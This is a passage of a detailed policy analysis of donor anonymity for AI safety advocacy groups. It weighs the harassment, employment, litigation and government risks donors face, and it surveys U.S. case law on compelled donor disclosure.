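Public First Action gave Transformer no reason for its policy of not commenting on donors. Nonprofits usually defend such a policy by arguing that donors would suffer if the public knew their names. The harm can be a death threat, a lost job, a subpoena, a tax investigation or an unkind article. Leaving a name off the public list does much more to protect a donor from a stranger with a grudge, who has only that list to go on, than from a federal investigator or a company with a lawsuit under way, who can demand the group's own records.

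As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly reported that an AI safety donor received a threat, lost a job or faced an investigation because of a gift. Several AI safety groups have received subpoenas for information about their funders, and President Trump's allies have attacked one of the best-known donors, Dario Amodei, mostly for his warnings about AI and his position at Anthropic. A board judging the risk to its donors therefore has to rely largely on what happened to people who gave to other causes.

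### Strangers

Opponents of donor disclosure most often cite California's Proposition 8, the measure banning same-sex marriage that voters passed in November 2008. The state published the name, occupation and employer of people who gave $100 or more to either side. An anonymous person then used the data to build Eightmaps, a website that mapped the measure's donors. Justice Clarence Thomas argued in *Citizens United* in 2010 that compelled disclosure was unconstitutional, in an opinion that no other justice joined. He wrote that many supporters of the measure had suffered property damage or threats of violence or death.

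It is hard to tell how common harassment of Proposition 8 donors was. The main committee behind the measure went to court to keep its donors' names off the public record and filed several dozen sworn statements from supporters who described abuse. Tens of thousands of people had given to the committee, so the statements cover well under 1 percent of them, though many people who got an ugly phone call would never have signed one. Some of the incidents had nothing to do with donor disclosure. Thieves took yard signs, and some of the worst messages went to people who had spoken at rallies.

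People feel strongly about AI too, but the best-known threats so far have been against companies. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices in November 2025 after a report that a man once linked to the protest group Stop AI had threatened its staff. If that is a guide, donors to Leading the Future, whose names are already public, have at least as much to fear from strangers as donors to Public First Action.

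An ordinary donor is very unlikely to face violence from a stranger, though it would be very serious. Nasty messages are somewhat more likely and much less serious. Keeping the donor's name off public lists would prevent most of both. In some cases, so would listing a mailing address other than the donor's home, which the FEC allows.

### Employers and business partners

Some Proposition 8 donors also lost their jobs, and in these cases the donor list clearly mattered. Scott Eckern, the artistic director of a musical theater company in Sacramento, had given $1,000. Richard Raddon, who ran the Los Angeles Film Festival, had given $1,500. Both resigned within weeks of the vote, as people in their industries threatened boycotts.

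Brendan Eich's donation took longer to have consequences. Eich, a co-founder of Mozilla, the organization behind the Firefox web browser, gave $1,000 to the campaign in 2008. The gift became more widely known in 2012, when he was chief technology officer, and he kept his job. Mozilla made him chief executive in March 2014. Some employees publicly called for his resignation, the dating site OkCupid asked its visitors to stop using Firefox, and he stepped down in less than two weeks.

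The risk to AI safety donors depends on where they work. An Anthropic engineer who gives to Public First's super PAC is funding the same cause as the company and its chief executive, so Anthropic is unlikely to object. An OpenAI engineer who gives to it would be funding campaigns against candidates whom the company's president has paid to elect. Privacy from employers would matter most to the employees of OpenAI and other Anthropic rivals who, by Carson's account, gave to the nonprofit.

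There is some evidence on how OpenAI treats dissent, though none of it concerns donors. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote in October 2025 that staff were free to disagree with the company about regulation, and pointed to the debate over an earlier California AI bill. But that same week Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, began a public criticism of the company's legal tactics with the words "At what is possibly a risk to my whole career".

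California law gives these donors some protection by forbidding employers to control their employees' political activities or threaten to fire them over politics. It doesn't help a startup founder who hopes to raise money from Andreessen Horowitz. An investor can turn a founder down without giving a reason, and the founder would probably never find out whether a donation was a factor. No one has documented such a case, but we would expect that even if it happens, because it would be so hard to detect.

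Anonymity protects donors better from employers and investors than from anyone else in this section, because employers and investors would usually have no other way to learn about a donation. But it is most useful to a fairly small group of donors, and a nonprofit that hides every name to protect them also hides the names of donors who face no such risk.

### Opponents in court

The most direct attempt to learn who funds AI safety groups came from OpenAI, in a lawsuit that Elon Musk had started. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later set up a competitor, xAI, sued to stop it from becoming a more conventional for-profit company. OpenAI (2025) countersued that April, calling Musk's offer to buy the company a "fake takeover bid" and asking the court to stop further attacks. It also suspected that some of its nonprofit critics were working for Musk.

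At least seven nonprofits that had criticized OpenAI then received subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony), according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). They included Encode, a policy group with three full-time employees, which had worked on California's AI transparency law, SB 53; the Midas Project, a watchdog with one employee; the Future of Life Institute; and the San Francisco Foundation, a large community charity.

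Zvi Mowshowitz's scathing blog post *OpenAI #15* reproduces the Encode subpoena in full. Several of the subpoena's nine requests concern Musk, including one for records of any gift that he or his companies had made or considered making. In the fifth, which is not limited to Musk, OpenAI asked for documents showing all of Encode's funding sources, including the identity of every contributor and the amount and date of each contribution. That is more than a super PAC has to publish, because the request set no minimum amount. In the seventh, OpenAI asked for all documents and communications about SB 53, which Encode had been lobbying for while OpenAI sought changes to it.

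OpenAI said it issued the subpoenas to find out whether competitors were behind its critics. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, and Kwon wrote that Encode's funding was not "fully disclosed", as Goldman (2025) reported in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, asked whether the groups' backers held stakes in rival companies worth billions of dollars. Kwon called the subpoenas a routine step in litigation and said that broad wording is standard because lawyers expect to negotiate it down.

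A company in a lawsuit with a competitor has a reason to ask whether that competitor is paying the company's critics. The Future of Life Institute took $10 million from Musk in 2015 and announced it at the time. The evidence about the other groups was weak. The chair of one, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC, which OpenAI took as a possible link to Musk. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reports that the elderly couple who owned the house had named the company after the street's former name. OpenAI's demand for the names of all donors went far beyond what it needed to find out whether Musk was one of them.

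The groups suffered more than their donors. Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, described the case of Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, which had taken in less than $75,000 the year before. Johnston said he would happily have answered a question about Musk, but OpenAI also asked for communications about its restructuring, which would have exposed confidential sources. When he tried to buy legal insurance afterward, every insurer turned him down, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars.

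OpenAI obtained little through its legal demands. Encode objected and handed over nothing, and Calvin said the company never replied. Johnston avoided producing everything OpenAI had asked for. Kwon complained that most of the company's questions were still unanswered, adding, "Discovery is now closed, and that's that." In August 2025 a magistrate judge blocked further discovery into Musk's $97.4 billion offer for OpenAI and any part Meta played in it, as Koenig (2025) reported in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*. That ruling did not settle whether a company may demand a critic's donor list. Musk's lawsuit failed in May 2026, when a jury found that he had sued too late and the judge dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

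Donor anonymity did not prevent the subpoenas, and OpenAI gave it as one reason for sending them. If a group had already published its funders, the fifth request would have revealed nothing new, but the group would probably still have received the other requests. The San Francisco Foundation met OpenAI's representatives and told them it had no relationship with Musk, but OpenAI subpoenaed it months later.

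Another company could try the same thing, and a group that campaigns against large companies should expect one to do so eventually. The likely harm to the donor is moderate, since a rival company's lawyers would learn the name, possibly under a court order not to share it. A small group, however, can face a legal bill larger than its budget. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* lists the subpoenas among the reasons nonprofit leaders remained uneasy about OpenAI after it completed its restructuring.

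### The state

In mid-September 2026, Trump administration officials began attacking effective altruism, according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026). The movement grew up around a few Oxford philosophers from 2009 onward. Its members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and many fund or work on AI safety. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" and that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called the movement's ideology "dangerous".

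A week or so later, a memo by a Trump political adviser outside the government was circulating in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy for *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*. The adviser claimed that the movement "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the network's builders. Daniela Amodei's husband once ran a philanthropy that funds AI safety, and the adviser used such ties in the case against the company. Both Amodeis say they do not belong to the movement.

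This political attack is the closest anyone in or around the government is known to have come to targeting an AI safety donor. Curi and Caputo reported no legal action against anyone for giving money. The Pentagon did label Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, but that was in a dispute over the limits the company set on military use of its models. Writing the memo did not require a donor list, because Amodei runs one of the most prominent companies in the world and the connections in the memo had been public for years.

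Critics outside government have joined the attack on effective altruism. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an investigation for the student-run *Stanford Review*, accused the movement of using a "sprawling network" of political committees, philanthropies and research groups in a premeditated effort to win public support for slowing AI down. A donor might well resent appearing in such an article, but even hostile scrutiny of a political network is ordinary journalism.

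Investigations by the tax authorities are more serious. On November 17, 2026, the *New York Times* reported from an internal memo that the IRS had opened at least four criminal investigations as part of the administration's crackdown on left-wing groups, which followed the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in 2025. The pages the newspaper saw do not identify the groups or show what happened to the cases, as quoted in Political Wire's *IRS Opens Criminal Probes Into Left-Wing Groups* (2026). *The IRS has launched at least 4 criminal probes into left-wing groups* (Walker, 2026) adds that the agency had looked at Venmo payment records of people protesting outside an immigration jail in Newark, and at organizations that officials believed were funding the protests.

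Nothing suggests that an AI safety group is among the four. The presidential directive behind the investigations targeted "antifa" and political violence. But according to Walker, it left terms such as "anti-Americanism" undefined. Officials have since started describing effective altruism as the opposite of Americanism. That is weak evidence of any plan to investigate AI groups, but a careful lawyer would still mention it to a board.

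Congress can also demand records. In August 2026, two left-wing nonprofits, BreakThrough News and the People's Forum, were fighting subpoenas from the House Ways and Means Committee about the funding network of Neville Roy Singham, a wealthy former software executive. They accused the committee of McCarthyism (Dorgan 2026, *Singham-linked nonprofits fight House subpoenas, accuse lawmakers of McCarthy-era 'witch hunt'*).

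Anonymity can at most delay investigators like these. The IRS can ask a 501(c)(4) for its larger donors' names, and it can also go to banks and payment companies. But privacy can prevent retaliation that needs no investigation. An official who wants to deny someone a contract, hold up a merger or attack them on television needs only a name, and a super PAC's reports list donors' names and employers. A rich donor whose businesses depend on federal decisions has good reason to worry about this, more than an engineer who gives $5,000 does.

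The government can also hurt a group without targeting its donors. In April 2026 the Justice Department indicted the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights organization, on fraud charges. Vanguard Charitable, Fidelity Charitable and Charles Schwab's DAFgiving360, three of the largest sponsors of donor-advised funds, then stopped their account holders from giving to it, although no court had convicted the Center and the IRS had not revoked its tax exemption. Simani (2026), in *Wall Street's Nonprofits Use Selective, Opaque Logic to Defund Charities*, found that the sponsors kept funding other institutions with serious legal troubles and would not fully explain the difference. A former general counsel of Vanguard Charitable told the reporter that sponsors make such decisions to protect their own reputations.

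About a quarter of individual giving in the United States goes through donor-advised funds. A charity that relies on these funds to keep its donors private also relies on a few financial firms being willing to send it grants. If prosecutors indicted an AI safety charity, those firms could stop its grants out of caution, even if its donors' names stayed private.

Pressure from the state is the hardest of the four dangers to estimate. It grew during 2025 and 2026, has reached several nonprofits, and can destroy an organization. So far, the pressure on AI safety donors has been only rhetorical.

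### When pressure is accountability

Donors on the other side have already felt the effects of being named. Greg Brockman planned to give Leading the Future a second $25 million after his family's first, but some OpenAI employees objected strongly. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, reported on the argument in internal Slack messages, and Hashim and Irwin wrote that Transformer's own reporting reportedly helped set it off. Around the end of September, Brockman told staff that there were no plans to give the second $25 million, calling the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Ron Conway, another donor to the network, also came to regret giving, according to Jay Carney, who works for him.

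Nobody in these accounts threatened Brockman, who kept the job and the money. Colleagues who would have to live with the consequences of the gift argued against it, and Brockman changed course. This is how people who favor disclosure want it to work. Supporters of AI regulation who were pleased by the outcome can hardly claim that their own large donors deserve protection from the same kind of argument.

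Eich's case is harder. His critics used lawful means, and a chief executive speaks for an organization in a way that a programmer does not. But the gift was only $1,000, was more than five years old, and had nothing to do with web browsers. Reasonable people still disagree about whether he was held to account or punished for an opinion. Eckern and Raddon had less power than Eich and no say over marriage law beyond their own votes and small gifts. Boycotts are legal, but the case for calling their treatment accountability is weaker still.

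The most useful way to judge the risk is by what the critics do. Threats, vandalism, publishing a home address and harassing someone's family are wrong whatever the gift was. Criticism, reporting and protest are a normal result of spending money on politics, and larger gifts should draw more of them. Firing someone over a gift falls in between, and it looks more like a reprisal the smaller the gift and the more junior the donor. A group that hides a $10 million donor to spare them bad press is protecting them from something its opponents' donors have to face.

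### Whether disclosure deters giving

Even if named donors rarely come to harm, fear of harm could keep people from giving. Surveys of what people say they would do have given different answers from studies of what donors did.

*Disclosure Costs*, a 2007 survey by Dick Carpenter, polled more than 2,000 residents of six states about gifts to ballot-measure campaigns. About four in five supported disclosure in general, but more than 56 percent opposed it when it would include their own name and address, and more than 71 percent when it would include their employer. About 60 percent said they would think twice about giving if their details became public. The survey's publisher, the Institute for Justice, had a stake in the answers because it is a libertarian law firm that brings lawsuits against disclosure laws. People who think twice may still give, and people tend to say they dislike giving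 out personal details but then do so routinely.

Raymond La Raja, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, ran a better test in 2014 with data from the 2011 Cooperative Congressional Election Study. In his experiment, people who were told that a contribution would make their identity public were more likely to say they would give nothing, or would give a smaller amount that kept their names private. The effect was strongest for people surrounded by others with different political views. The experiment dealt with small gifts to candidates, and respondents had no real money at stake.

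In 2016, law professors Abby Wood and Douglas Spencer studied records of individual donors in state elections from 2000 to 2008, when some states made contributions more visible and others did not. They checked whether donors in the states that did were more likely to stop giving, and found an average drop of less than one donor per candidate. Courts tend to worry about small donors and donors with views far from the mainstream, but neither group was more likely to quit than other donors. However, the records do not include people who never gave because they feared being listed.

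A 2017 field experiment helps reconcile the findings. The economists Ricardo Perez-Truglia and Guillermo Cruces sent letters to 92,000 people who had contributed to 2012 presidential campaigns, and varied the information in the letters about how visible contributions were. Greater visibility raised giving by supporters of the locally dominant party relative to supporters of the other party. So publicity may have little effect on total giving but still change who gives, discouraging people whose neighbors disagree with them and encouraging those whose neighbors agree.

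The AI researchers who gave openly to Public First's super PACs fit that pattern. They knew the FEC would publish their names. Most of the money came from Anthropic staff, who work among people likely to approve, though a Google DeepMind employee also gave. These gifts show that some well-informed people consider the risk acceptable, but we can't infer from them what an OpenAI employee would do, because such an employee is closer to the participants in La Raja's experiment who were surrounded by people who disagreed with them.

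The much larger sum that went to the nonprofit doesn't prove that its donors were afraid, either. Some may have wanted to fund policy work without ever thinking about elections, and others may have given to whichever entity the fundraiser suggested. None of these studies covers the donors who matter most to this dispute, people who can give $1 million or more to a national campaign. They have more to lose from a hostile government than a $100 donor does, but they can also afford lawyers and security.

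### Checking a donor's claim of risk

If a donor says being named is too dangerous, the board can ask the donor these questions, and critics can ask the board most of them.

- Who would do the harm, and what exactly would they do? "Backlash" is too vague. "My manager reports to someone who funds the other side" is an answer that a board can check.
- Has it happened to anyone similar? A threat against a donor to the same group last year counts for much more than Proposition 8. Ask for the messages, dates and police reports.
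- Did a donor list cause the harm in that example, or was the person already a target because of their job or their speeches? Amodei would be one without having given a dollar.
- Could the same people get the name anyway? If the fear is a subpoena or the IRS, leaving the donor off a public list won't help much, and the donor should hear that before giving.
- Would hiding one detail be enough? A donor afraid of visitors at home may need only a different mailing address. One afraid of an employer has a harder problem, because the FEC requires the employer's name.
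- How large is the gift? Someone giving $2,000 has little influence over an election and may have a lot to lose. Someone giving $5 million has bought influence that voters have a reason to know about, so the evidence of danger should be correspondingly strong.
- Would the board accept the same reason from a donor to Leading the Future? If it would call that donor's worry a fear of criticism, it should use the same words for its own.
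- Did the donor ask for privacy, or did the group promise it to everyone? A blanket promise means that no one has assessed any particular donor's risk.
- Is the danger still there? Someone who has since left OpenAI may no longer mind, and nobody will know unless the group asks again.

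## What courts accept as a reason for donor privacy

Courts have ruled on claims for donor privacy since the 1950s. They usually let governments require election spenders to name their donors, and they excuse a group only if it proves that its donors would probably be harmed. They are much more suspicious when an official demands a group's private records for another purpose.

### The first exemptions

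In 1956 Alabama sued to expel the NAACP, the civil rights organization, for failing to register as an out-of-state corporation. A state judge ordered it to hand over records that included the names and addresses of all its Alabama members. The NAACP handed over most of the records, including the names of its officers, but withheld the list of ordinary members, and the judge fined it $100,000 for contempt.

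In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that the NAACP did not have to give Alabama its membership list. The group had shown, and Alabama had not disputed, that members whose names came out in the past had lost jobs and faced economic reprisals and threats of violence. The state said it needed the list to decide whether the NAACP was doing business in Alabama, but the names of ordinary members had no real bearing on that. Alabama also argued that private citizens, not the state, would carry out any reprisals, but the justices replied that the state's demand would set those reprisals in motion.

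The Court first applied this reasoning to campaign money in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), a challenge to the law that made federal campaigns name donors of more than $100. It used a test now called exacting scrutiny, under which the government must show a substantial relation between the disclosure and a sufficiently important interest. The justices found three such interests. Disclosure lets voters see where a candidate's money comes from, and so whose interests the candidate may serve. It discourages corruption, because people who know the donors can watch for favors. It also produces the records officials need to enforce contribution limits.

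Some of these interests apply less to super PACs, because contributions to them are not limited and, according to *Citizens United*, their independent spending does not corrupt candidates. The main remaining interest is in letting voters know who is paying, though the government also needs to catch foreign and straw donors. The appeals court that opened the way for these groups in 2010 found those reasons sufficient and, in the same decision, upheld the groups' duty to report donors.

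Small parties had asked in *Buckley* for a blanket exemption from disclosure. The Court refused, because their best evidence was testimony that one or two people had declined to give. But it said a party could win an exemption by showing a "reasonable probability" that disclosure would expose its contributors to threats, harassment or reprisals from officials or private parties. Past harassment of members or the organization would count as proof, and so would a pattern of threats. A new group with no history could point to the treatment of people with similar views.

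The Socialist Workers Party met that test in *Brown v. Socialist Workers* (1982). The party had about sixty members in Ohio, which required it to name its campaign contributors. It proved that members had received threatening calls and hate mail, that someone had fired shots at one of its offices, and that 22 members around the country had lost their jobs in the year before the trial because they belonged to the party. The FBI had also run a secret program to disrupt the party. All nine justices agreed that Ohio could not make it name its contributors. The state also had little reason to worry about corruption, because the party had almost no chance of winning office.

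The exemption depends on current evidence of harassment. For decades the FEC excused the party from naming its federal contributors, but in 2017 it declined to renew the exemption because there was too little evidence of recent harassment.

### Bigger groups and weaker claims

Donor privacy advocates often cite *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), which protected anonymous political writing. Margaret McIntyre had handed out leaflets against a school tax, some of them signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers", and Ohio fined her $100. The Supreme Court voted seven to two to strike down Ohio's ban on unsigned campaign literature. But McIntyre wrote the leaflets herself and spent a modest amount of her own money on a local ballot question. The majority distinguished Ohio's ban from laws that require organizations to report their election spending. A donor who pays for a super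 PAC's television ads is much closer to the people those laws cover than to McIntyre.

Eight justices upheld disclosure requirements in *Citizens United* (2010), which also freed corporations to spend on elections. The nonprofit Citizens United wanted to advertise a film attacking Hillary Clinton without naming the ads' funders, and said its donors might face retaliation. Justice Anthony Kennedy answered that the group had disclosed its donors for years and could not identify any retaliation against them.

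Later that year, *Doe v. Reed* concerned people who had signed a petition to overturn Washington State's domestic partnership law. Activists planned to post the signers' names online in searchable form. The Court ruled eight to one that states may generally release petitions, since most concern matters such as taxes, which rarely provoke reprisals. The sponsors could still try to prove that their own signers were in danger, but a district judge ruled against them in 2011.

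Justice Antonin Scalia doubted that the Constitution protected the signers' anonymity at all. "Requiring people to stand up in public for their political acts fosters civic courage," he wrote, and he thought democracy was doomed without that courage. Justice Samuel Alito, by contrast, wrote that if the evidence about California's Proposition 8 could not win an exemption, one might wonder whether the exemption gave petition signers any meaningful protection.

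Proposition 8's main committee failed to win an exemption from disclosing its donors. It had dozens of sworn statements alleging harassment, but the judge noted that the Socialist Workers, who had won an exemption, were a tiny party, while this committee had raised tens of millions of dollars for a measure that seven million people voted for. He also thought that much of the conduct in the statements was typical of a controversial campaign. In 2014 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that it was too late to exempt the committee because the names had been online for five years.

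So a group can show real threats against some of its supporters and still lose in court. That seems right for a committee whose side won a statewide election, but it is hard on a donor such as Scott Eckern, who gave $1,000 and could not control how large the campaign became.

### California's charity files

The biggest victory for donor privacy since 1958 came in a case about charity regulation, not elections. California required charities that raised money in the state to send the attorney general their Schedule B, the list of major donors they already gave the IRS. The office was supposed to keep these lists confidential. Two conservative charities, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation and the Thomas More Law Center, refused to send theirs and sued when the state threatened fines.

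In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court described how badly California had protected charities' confidential donor lists. The Foundation found nearly 2,000 confidential Schedule Bs, the tax forms that list major donors, on the attorney general's public website, dozens of them the day before trial. One of its experts could open hundreds of thousands of confidential documents by changing a digit in a web address. The charities that sued also presented evidence that they and their supporters had faced bomb threats, stalking and violence. A contractor working at the Foundation's headquarters had posted that he could easily walk into the chief executive's office and slit his throat.

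California lost mainly because it hardly used the donor lists it collected. About 60,000 charities renewed their registration each year, and nearly all had to file a list, known as Schedule B. The trial judge found no case in which having a Schedule B before an investigation had helped the state's enforcement work. Investigators who suspected fraud could get the list with a subpoena or an audit letter. The office had never considered relying on those instead, and one official testified to seeing "no reason to change what we've been doing."

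The justices struck down the whole requirement by six votes to three, including for charities whose donors were not at risk. They added to exacting scrutiny the condition that a disclosure rule be narrowly tailored to the government's purpose, though it need not be the least restrictive option. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected that groups no longer had to prove that disclosure would harm anyone. That is true when a rule is not narrowly tailored, but Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a group challenging a narrowly tailored rule may still have to show that disclosure would expose donors to harassment and reprisals.

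The Constitution permits a public website of campaign donors but forbids California's confidential file of charities' donors because the two serve different purposes. Voters can use a campaign donor's name as soon as it is published, so nearly every name the government collects serves its purpose. California was collecting tens of thousands of donor lists in case it needed one later.

The *Bonta* ruling does little for donors worried about public campaign records, because it left campaign finance reports alone. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Smith recalls that in 2008 a group called Accountable America used names from such reports to write to nearly 10,000 conservative donors, threatening to publicize their names if they kept giving.

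The ruling did not decide whether the federal requirement that California had copied could stand. Roberts noted that tax collection and tax exemption might raise different issues. In November 2026 the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio and three other states, upheld the rule that charities must report substantial donors to the IRS (Brunson 2026, *The Buckeye Institute and Donor Disclosure*). The Buckeye Institute, an Ohio think tank, had argued that the rule violated its freedom of association. The majority treated the rule as a condition of a tax benefit and thought the institute could use an affiliate if it wanted more freedom. Brunson, a law professor, thinks the result is probably correct but doubts that a right is safe just because an affiliate could exercise it.

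### Election laws since *Bonta*

Privacy advocates hoped that narrow tailoring would bring down state election laws too. Most appeals courts have upheld them.

Rhode Island requires a nonprofit that spends $1,000 or more on certain election ads to report people who gave it at least $1,000, unless they have opted out of paying for such ads. The ads must also list the nonprofit's five largest donors. The First Circuit upheld the law in *Gaspee Project v. Mederos*, weeks after *Bonta*, partly because of the spending threshold and the opt-out.

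San Francisco went further with a rule that applies directly to pass-throughs. A ballot committee's ads there must name its top donors and, if one of those donors is itself a committee, that committee's top donors too. The Ninth Circuit refused to block the rule in *No on E v. Chiu* (2023). According to an earlier Courthouse News report, the judges thought that any First Amendment injury would be modest and that voters were better served by knowing who actually backed a measure.

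In *Wyoming Gun Owners v. Gray* (2023), the Tenth Circuit ruled for a gun rights group that Wyoming had fined $500 for not naming the donors behind a radio ad. The state lost because its law was vague. It required groups to disclose contributions that "relate to" their election ads, but this group kept all its money in one general fund, so neither it nor the state could tell which gifts related to the ad. The state had suggested that the group name all its donors, but the judges objected that this would expose people who had never supported its election message.

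Two years later the same court upheld New Mexico's law, which lets donors opt out. Bloomberg Tax's *New Mexico Political Donor Disclosure Law is Constitutional* (2025) reports that the vote was two to one. In the Tenth Circuit's *Rio Grande Foundation v. Oliver* (2025), a judge who wanted the full court to rehear the case objected that the panel had upheld an "expansive" requirement despite the stringent test. The challengers then asked the Supreme Court to take the case.

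In its reply brief, the Rio Grande Foundation (2026) accepted that a government may require a nonprofit to disclose its donors when its independent spending explicitly or implicitly urges a vote for or against a candidate, provided the law passes exacting scrutiny. It contested disclosure only for ads that mention a candidate shortly before an election without urging a vote. Public First Action's ad praising Josh Gottheimer would arguably be one of these if it ran close enough to an election. But the super PACs it funds run ads that urge people to vote for or against candidates. Even under the foundation's argument, Congress could probably write a law requiring Public First Action to name the donors behind those ads.

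Other groups think the lower courts have misread *Bonta*. In August, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2026), which won that case, urged the Supreme Court to take up an Alaska case and stop what it called the "increasing misapplication" of the ruling.

### The Arizona cases

Arizona's Proposition 211, which requires disclosure of the original sources of election money, has been a hard test of how far disclosure can go. Americans for Prosperity and its sister foundation, the winner in *Bonta*, challenged it in federal court under the First Amendment. A district judge dismissed the case, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the law on September 30, 2026 (Fischer 2026, *Appeals court upholds Arizona's anti-dark-money law*). Other challenges remain, according to Campaign Legal Center's *Federal Court Upholds Landmark Campaign Finance Transparency Law in Arizona*. The Center's affiliate represents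 the law's sponsor in the case.

Two conservative nonprofits and two anonymous donors sued separately under the state constitution. In June 2026, in *Center for Arizona Policy v. Arizona Secretary of State*, four of the Arizona Supreme Court's seven justices refused to strike down the law as a whole. They pointed out that Arizona had required some election disclosure since before statehood, and that the challengers had described danger only to themselves. Donors to a bond measure or a city council race rarely face retaliation.

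The majority also read the law to protect unwitting donors. Suppose someone gives to a church, which later gives to a group that buys campaign ads. The justices held that the law requires disclosure of that donor's name only if the donor had notice and a chance to opt out. They left open who must send the notice when money passes through several organizations, a practical problem for anyone who wants to copy the law.

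All seven justices, however, let the challengers try to prove they deserved an exemption. The Center for Arizona Policy, which campaigns against abortion, had received messages saying that people were praying for its staff to die soon. A vandal had damaged the car of an employee at the other nonprofit. The two donors swore they would give less if the state published their names.

The majority called this evidence "minimally sufficient," noting that neither nonprofit had shown harassment of a donor or harassment connected with campaign ads, and that their affiliated political committees had already named donors without apparent trouble. It let the case continue at this early stage because nobody could have harassed the nonprofits' donors over a list that did not yet exist. The nonprofits still have to win in the lower court.

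### When someone demands the list

A group under investigation has stronger protection than one that buys election ads. First Choice Women's Resource Centers runs anti-abortion pregnancy centers in New Jersey. The state's attorney general subpoenaed its donors' names, addresses, phone numbers and employers so he could ask a sample of them whether they had mistakenly believed the centers provided abortions, according to Religion Clause's *Pregnancy Resource Center Has Standing to Challenge Subpoena for Donor Records* (2026).

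On April 29, 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously allowed First Choice to challenge the subpoena in federal court without waiting for a state court to enforce it. Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues (2026) explain in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* that the Court reasoned that merely issuing the demand would deter donors and so had already injured the group. The American Civil Liberties Union, which supports abortion rights, backed First Choice.

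The U.S. Supreme Court's ruling in the anti-abortion centers' subpoena case is narrower than some reports suggested. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Sides With Anti-Abortion Centers in Subpoena Fight* (2026) said the justices had found that the attorney general's office likely violated the First Amendment. Two months after the ruling, the Arizona Supreme Court read it as a decision about who may sue, with no effect on election disclosure laws. The Arizona court's reading is safer for a board to rely on.

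Federal courts also restrict what private opponents can demand in a lawsuit. In 2009 couples challenging Proposition 8 asked its sponsors for their internal campaign messages, and the Ninth Circuit blocked the request. It held that once a group shows that a demand would probably chill its political activity, the other side must prove that the material is highly relevant and unavailable elsewhere. That court's rulings bind the judges who handled Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, so Encode would have had a good argument against naming every funder, but a weaker one against saying whether Musk or his companies had funded it.

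Congress is the exception. In 1970 a Senate subcommittee subpoenaed the bank records of a nonprofit that ran antiwar coffeehouses near military bases. The group objected that the records would reveal its donors, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1975 that judges could not block the subpoena, because the Constitution protects lawmakers from lawsuits over their legislative work.

### Could an AI safety group win an exemption?

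Public First Action does not need an exemption from disclosure now, because no law requires it to name the donors behind its gifts to super PACs. It would need one if Congress adopted a rule like Arizona's. The group or its allies might also ask for one in a state race, or for a super PAC that must already report its contributors.

If an AI safety group asked a court today to exempt it from disclosing its donors, its lawyers would probably start with the government's hostility, since reprisals by officials count under *Buckley*. They could cite the Pentagon's attacks on effective altruism and the memo circulating in the White House that named Dario and Daniela Amodei. They would then turn to OpenAI's subpoenas to at least seven nonprofits, which count as evidence of how groups with similar views are treated. They might add the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

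A judge would find weaknesses in all the evidence that AI safety donors risk retaliation. Officials have criticized a movement and a chief executive, but nobody has shown that they punished anyone for a donation. OpenAI issued its subpoenas in a real lawsuit, and the groups that received them mostly did not hand over their records. The Pentagon and Anthropic were in dispute over the military's use of Anthropic's models. The Socialist Workers Party had stronger evidence, including firings, gunshots and FBI files.

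The group's own record would also weaken its case. Amodei, Jan Leike and others gave to its super PACs under their own names, with no reported reprisals, and the government's lawyers would quote Kennedy's answer to Citizens United. Public First Action says it has raised more than $80 million, and two former congressmen lead it, so it looks more like the Proposition 8 committee than the Socialist Workers Party, which had about sixty members in Ohio.

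Most of the missing evidence is testimony that the group could collect if the danger is real. Donors could swear, anonymously if necessary, to what they fear and how much less they would give if named. The group would also need the proof a careful board would ask for, such as dated threats or evidence that someone lost a job or contract because of a gift to an AI safety cause.

With a few good statements, the group might get as far as the Arizona nonprofits have, but it looks unlikely to win at trial based on what is publicly known. An exemption for particular donors is more plausible than one for all donors. An OpenAI engineer who has messages from a hostile manager has a claim, unlike a retired investor with no business before the government. Donors to Leading the Future could seek exemptions under the same test, and the reported threat against OpenAI's staff in 2025 is at least as strong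 as any evidence the safety side can cite.

The procedure is a further obstacle. The Socialist Workers got their federal exemption from the FEC, but the FEC could not grant exemptions while it lacked a quorum. During that time, a group would have had to sue, which is expensive and could attract the publicity it wanted to avoid.

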